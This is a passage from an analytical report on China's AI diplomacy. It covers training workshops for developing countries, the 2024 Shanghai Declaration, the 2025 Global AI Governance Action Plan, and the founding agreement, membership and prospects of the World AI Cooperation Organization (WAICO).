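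Several participants were enthusiastic. Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry called three workshops in about fifteen months "remarkably fast" and said that China was taking "real steps", as quoted in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). He hoped to strengthen AI cooperation between Egypt and China. John Nusu Nwamanzi, a Kenyan official at the Beijing workshop, hoped to take home insights for his country's science and economy. Milambo credited China with help on weather warnings and farming, and praised its "humility and generosity". Chinese state outlets published all these comments while the workshops were under way, so they are evidence of good will and expectations, but not of whether any official later wrote a better AI policy or started a project at home.

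More tangible work has taken place outside the workshops. Yao reports that Mazu, a Chinese early-warning system for extreme weather, was running in seven countries by April 2026, including Pakistan and Solomon Islands. In September 2025 Laos released a national AI model trained on Lao text, developed through a joint centre with China. Both projects resemble work the 2024 plan said China was "ready" to do. But Yao presents them as part of China's work since its 2025 Governance Action Plan, and the 2024 plan may have had little to do with either.

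The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Centre in Shanghai says it offers the BRICS countries knowledge exchange, joint research and capacity-building, in a profile on UNIDO's site, *China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre*. Much of its visible activity concerns business. In July 2025 it launched a committee of companies and a framework to "guide the global expansion of AI enterprises", in the words of its deputy director, quoted in China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). Summer-school students who visited in July 2026 tried Tencent's palm-payment system, Chinese smart glasses and a robotic exoskeleton, and staff showed them an AI assistant for companies seeking international partners, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Exploring AI Governance, Shaping the BRICS Future* (2026).

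China has since promised more training. At the May 2026 meeting, Fu announced regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific with the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. In July, Xi pledged 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). That is about 1,000 places a year, compared with a total of 75 participants at the two numbered workshops of 2025.

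### Dependence and choice

Critics worry that this kind of help ties poorer countries to Chinese suppliers. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, explains how that could happen. Chinese firms increasingly sell telecom networks, data centres and applications as a bundle, along with rules for governing them. Because the parts work together, a government that buys one has a reason to buy the next, and each purchase makes changing supplier more expensive. DFRLab also sees the bundle as serving a "state-centric" digital order that puts government control above individual rights.

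The training programmes provide solid evidence for the commercial part of this criticism. Another example, after the product presentations in Shanghai, is a two-week course that China's science ministry ran in April 2026 for 21 people from 12 developing countries. Its lecturers included staff from the phone maker OPPO, ByteDance and the AI company MiniMax, whose speaker worked in global commercial operations. The participants also visited Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026).

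The evidence on political norms is thinner. In the same course, an associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism lectured on AI and China's model of governance, so Chinese trainers do teach their own system, but this doesn't show whether officials adopt it at home. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* finds state-centred thinking in two terms Fu used at the group's launch, "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism". China may mean them that way, but a government can endorse such general terms without accepting China's rules.

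Countries that buy Chinese technology do not always adopt Chinese rules. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence think tank critical of China, argues that the spread of Chinese open models is creating strategic dependence. But its *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South* also cites reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which all take part in China's Digital Silk Road, draw their rules from their own political traditions, the EU and the UN.

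Some African governments also buy technology from more than one country. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans. But Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT commission, told Semafor that he was developing a national AI model that local startups could build on with either Chinese or American models. Cameroon, one of WAICO's founders, is testing an AI model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

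How much choice a country keeps depends largely on the technology it has adopted. Users of an open model can modify it to remove unwanted restrictions, or replace it fairly easily by downloading another. Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for its Southeast Asian language model, and could change again. A cloud system that holds a government's data is much harder to replace. Yao reports that a company in Cambodia has built one on Huawei's technology for government departments and banks. Yao, who is generally favourable to China's programme, warns against creating "new forms of dependency" and argues that cooperation should go beyond short-term training to develop local computing power, skilled people and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

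## The Shanghai Declaration and the road to the WAICO proposal

On 4 July 2024, three days after the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, China returned to the wider subject of AI governance at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The organisers released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which gives the UN a larger role in governing AI than the resolution did. China proposed WAICO at the same conference a year later.

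### A trade fair with a diplomatic meeting

Several Chinese ministries and the Shanghai city government founded WAIC in 2018 to connect AI companies, researchers and developers, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. It is still largely a trade fair, where more than 1,100 companies showed over 3,000 products in 2026. Since 2024, however, the organisers have held it alongside a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and more senior guests have come. The 2024 opening drew the chief justice of Brazil's supreme court and the heads of the BRICS countries' development bank and the UN's industrial development agency. In 2026, Xi gave the opening speech, and 102 countries and international organisations sent representatives, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

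Sixth Tone attributes the change to AI's growing importance to economies and to competition between states. The format also suits China as host. At the UN, China had needed four rounds of consultations to produce a text nobody would oppose. In Shanghai, it controlled the programme, and ministers who came for the diplomacy could meet Chinese AI companies in the exhibition halls.

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference by asking countries to exchange researchers, keep supply chains stable and create an "open, fair and nondiscriminatory environment for AI development", according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). He also wanted them to align their "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Li did not yet propose an organisation for this work, but both quoted phrases reappear almost word for word in WAICO's founding agreement.

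### The five parts of the Declaration

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has parts on development (the longest), safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. The declaration repeats the Initiative's call for equal rights, opportunities and rules and its demand that foreign suppliers obey local law, and adds respect for the buyer's "religious and cultural traditions and values". But it does not use the word "sovereignty", mention open source or criticize "unilateral coercive measures". China's complaint about export controls is reduced to a request to "avoid technical barriers". The milder wording suited a mixed audience, which included the head of the American chip-design software company Synopsys.

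The second part covers "AI safety", a term missing from the English version of the Initiative. The Declaration emphasises data security and privacy. It favours AI that people can review, monitor and trace, "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". It repeats the Initiative's phrase about a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels", and adds ethics reviews and industry self-regulation.

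The Initiative had left open whether testing was a national task. The Declaration treats it as one, encouraging countries to set up testing systems "in light of their national conditions". It still does not define a high-risk system or discuss what to do if a developer loses control of one. Most of the dangers it names are misuse by people, such as hacking, terrorism, organised crime and the theft of personal data.

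The Declaration uses some of its strongest wording on disinformation: "We decide to jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, while respecting "international and domestic legal frameworks". Domestic law includes censorship law, and the Declaration does not mention human rights, so a government could cite this passage when suppressing criticism.

The Shanghai Declaration's three paragraphs on governance advocate "an AI governance mechanism of a global scope" and support the UN as "the main channel". In resolution 78/311, UN members had given the organisation a central role only in development cooperation. China no longer needed their consent to the wording, so it could extend that role to AI governance. But a main channel does not exclude others, and a "mechanism" could be anything from a yearly meeting to a new organisation. The Declaration does not repeat the Initiative's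 support for talks on an international institution.

The rest of this part calls for a greater voice for developing countries, stronger accountability, and exchanges with international organisations on testing and certification. Companies, research institutes and individuals are to play their "due roles", which the text does not describe.

In its last two parts, the Declaration promises consultations and surveys to give the public a say in decisions on AI, more teaching about AI and its risks, and wider use of AI in health care, education, elderly care and environmental protection.

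### A declaration without signatories

The published text of the Declaration names no signatories, although much of it reads like a text negotiated between governments, with phrases such as "we agree" and "we resolve". The English version appeared on the Shanghai government's website on 5 July under the name of the city's Foreign Affairs Office. China Daily reported that "the event adopted" it, which leaves unclear who consented, since the roughly 1,000 people at the opening included business leaders and researchers as well as officials.

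There is no sign that any foreign state formally endorsed the Shanghai Declaration. The best clue is the line "We look forward to positive responses from governments" in its closing paragraph, which would be odd if governments had already agreed. The declaration is best understood as a Chinese statement in the first person plural, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, which named the participating countries.

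*China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) treats this openness as a strength. Cai, a professor at Fudan University, writes that China's texts do not limit cooperation to "membership" and that the Declaration serves to "extend and implement" the Initiative. The Declaration extends the Initiative, especially on safety and public participation, but contains no project, budget or timetable for implementing it. Cai also concedes that China "has long lagged behind in international mechanism-building" and lacks platforms for its proposals, a problem that a declaration without members could not solve.

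### The proposal of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, Li opened the next WAIC and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he pointed to public concern about deepfakes, the spread of AI and "hallucinations", the false statements that AI systems produce. He also said that global AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a framework with broad support. The organisation could reduce this fragmentation if most countries joined, but without the United States and Europe it would add another forum to the existing ones.

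The conference published a second text the same day, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which appears on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The plan has thirteen points and, like the Declaration, no signatories. It does not mention WAICO.

Much of the plan comes from the earlier texts. The UN is the "main channel", as in the Shanghai Declaration, and the proposals for risk testing and for management by category and tier come from the Initiative. Joint laboratories, training courses and shared datasets come from the Capacity-Building Action Plan of 2024. In the 2024 plan, China said what it was itself "ready" to do, but in the new one it encouraged "leading countries in AI", which would include the United States, to take such steps.

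Open source grew most in importance. The Initiative mentioned it in half a sentence and the Declaration not at all, but the 2025 plan devotes a whole point to it, proposing cross-border developer communities, safety guidelines and shared technical documentation. By then China had more to offer. MP-IDSA calls the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1 model a breakthrough because no Chinese company had released an open model of that quality before. However, the plan's call for open flow covers only "non-sensitive" technology, so a government could still withhold whatever it considered sensitive.

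Other additions include emergency responses to AI threats, energy and water standards, and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. The plan also supports two UN bodies that member states were about to set up, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On the same day, China proposed WAICO, which would be outside the UN. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, doubts that the UN's work on AI can lead to binding rules (Magliveras 2026).

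Xi took up the WAICO proposal at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. He said the organisation would work on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards", almost exactly Li's phrase of July 2024, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). China was still pursuing the Initiative, and submitted its text that same month to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025).

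### The founding agreement and its antecedents

The table compares the 2026 agreement, as Magliveras summarises its articles, with the earlier texts and speeches.

| Subject | Earlier texts and speeches | Founding agreement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | AI divide and capacity-building, in resolution 78/311 and the Capacity-Building Action Plan | Both among its purposes and functions |
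| Discrimination | "Non-discriminatory business environment" (resolution 78/311) | "Open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI |
| Coordination | Strategies, rules and standards (Li, July 2024) | The same three subjects |
| Business | "Supply-demand matchmaking events" (2025 Governance Action Plan) | A platform to match supply and demand among members |
| Military AI | Included in the Initiative, excluded from resolution 78/311 | Excluded |
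| Decisions | Consensus (Initiative) | Consensus, or a two-thirds majority if that fails |
| Money | No budget in any of the texts | Annual contributions, donations and income from projects |
| The UN | Talks on an institution (Initiative); "main channel" (Declaration) | "Convergence" with the UN process |

The agreement also adopts the purposes of the UN Charter and the Initiative's formula of consultation, contribution and shared benefits. Some of its language comes from the UN resolutions rather than from China's statements. One of its aims is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", which adds "ethical" to the wording of the American resolution of March 2024. The limit to civilian uses also follows the UN texts.

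The rules on voting and money have no precedent in the earlier Chinese statements. The Initiative had called for consensus, but WAICO's decision-making Council can vote if its members fail to reach it, so the other members could in theory outvote China. If all 38 states that China counted as founding members in November 2026 ratify the agreement, 26 would have to attend a meeting, and 18 votes could carry a decision if only 26 attended and all of them voted.

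Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. The Council will have to apply that condition carefully, because a Chinese AI company could donate to an organisation whose functions include finding customers for AI suppliers.

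The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so Magliveras warns that WAICO could start work with three members and would struggle if others were slow to follow. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China was the first country to ratify it.

WAICO differs most from the Initiative in being outside the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it "an independent intergovernmental international organization", and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Some UN agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, also have their own treaties and members, but formal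 agreements tie them to the UN. The WAICO agreement provides for cooperation with other international organisations and "convergence" with the UN process, a much looser connection.

Chinese officials present WAICO as compatible with the UN. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported from a government press conference that WAICO was a step "to practice multilateralism" and an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists support for the UN as one of the organisation's three priorities. These statements explain why China wanted an organisation and why it sees no conflict with the UN, but not why the organisation had to be independent.

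A likely reason is that a UN body would have needed the consent of governments that could dilute or block it, while a separate treaty needed only the countries that wanted to join. China had accepted much weaker wording to get resolution 78/311 adopted without a vote, and by 2025 its chances of an agreement with Washington were worse. Basu notes that the main diplomatic commitment in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published three days before Li's proposal, was to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

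### Who joined

On 30 and 31 July 2026, eight more countries joined the 29 original signatories: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 19 August the total was 38, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). These signatures superseded Basu's finding, published in May, that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing.

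Only some of the countries that supported the 2024 resolution later joined WAICO. Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Venezuela sponsored the draft that the UN circulated in June 2024 and have signed the WAICO agreement. Liberia, Nigeria and Syria also sponsored the draft but are not among the 37 members that SESEC lists. The comparison is rough, because these nine countries are only a third of the draft's sponsors and some may not have belonged to the core group of 19 for which China spoke. The final resolution had 143 co-sponsors, so at least 105 of them had not joined WAICO by November 2026.

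The United States, the most prominent Western co-sponsor, did not join, and MP-IDSA notes that no Western power has. Britain, France and Spain had sent diplomats to meetings of the Group of Friends, but none of them has joined. WAICO's European members are Belarus, Georgia, Serbia and Russia, though SESEC counts Russia under Asia. Magliveras expects the European Union to keep its distance because it already has an AI law.

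Taking part in China's programmes did not reliably lead to WAICO membership. Egypt, whose official had warmly praised the training workshops, is not on SESEC's list. Neither is Thailand, although its prime minister attended WAIC in 2026. Kenya became a founding member even though it had backed the American draft resolution in March 2024.

WAICO members have to ratify a treaty and pay annual contributions, and they may have to justify joining to the US government. Co-sponsorship carries no obligations, so the gap between 143 co-sponsors and 38 members does not mean that support for China fell.

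### Successor, caucus or rival

Chinese officials and scholars mostly describe WAICO as the next step in a consistent policy. The account published by Fudan University describes a move "from initiative to action". The repeated phrases partly support this, and Li's three subjects of coordination appear in his 2024 speech, Xi's proposal and the treaty. Yet readers of the Initiative or the Shanghai Declaration could not have predicted an independent organisation with votes and membership fees. Some Chinese commentators also stress how new it is. Xu (2025), writing for CGTN, called the proposal "a pivotal step in reimagining" the international order for AI.

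Basu expects WAICO to complement China's work at the UN. Members would reach a preliminary consensus on AI governance, which China would then use to coordinate their positions in New York and Geneva. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), the institute's researcher Veronika Blablová similarly sees WAICO as a "standing constituency" for China's UN positions. The clause on convergence with the UN process fits this account well, and the joint statements by the Group of Friends of China's Global Development Initiative are a precedent for such coordination. But 38 countries are only a fifth of the UN's members, and they may not vote as a bloc because governments such as those of Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia have their own interests.

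MP-IDSA argues that WAICO lets China discuss AI governance with non-Western countries on its own terms, and could grow into "an alternative regime with parallel norms and structures". SESEC traces WAICO to the Initiative but regards both as part of a long Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing rules. The agreement gives WAICO some means of becoming a rival, since members are to align their rules and technical standards. It would become one in practice if those standards conflicted with those of UN bodies and the established standards organisations, but WAICO has not yet issued any.

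Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, also sees WAICO as a parallel institution. But he argues in the CEIAS collection that it does not have to replace other forums to matter, because it would be enough for members to grow used to China's approach and promote it elsewhere. Caster and Basu largely agree on this, and they differ from MP-IDSA mainly in where they expect China's influence to appear.

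On the evidence so far, Blablová calls WAICO a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and she thinks it may not be chiefly a rule-making body. Leaders also brought practical proposals to Shanghai in July 2026. According to Caixin Global, Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for better access to advanced models and computing power.
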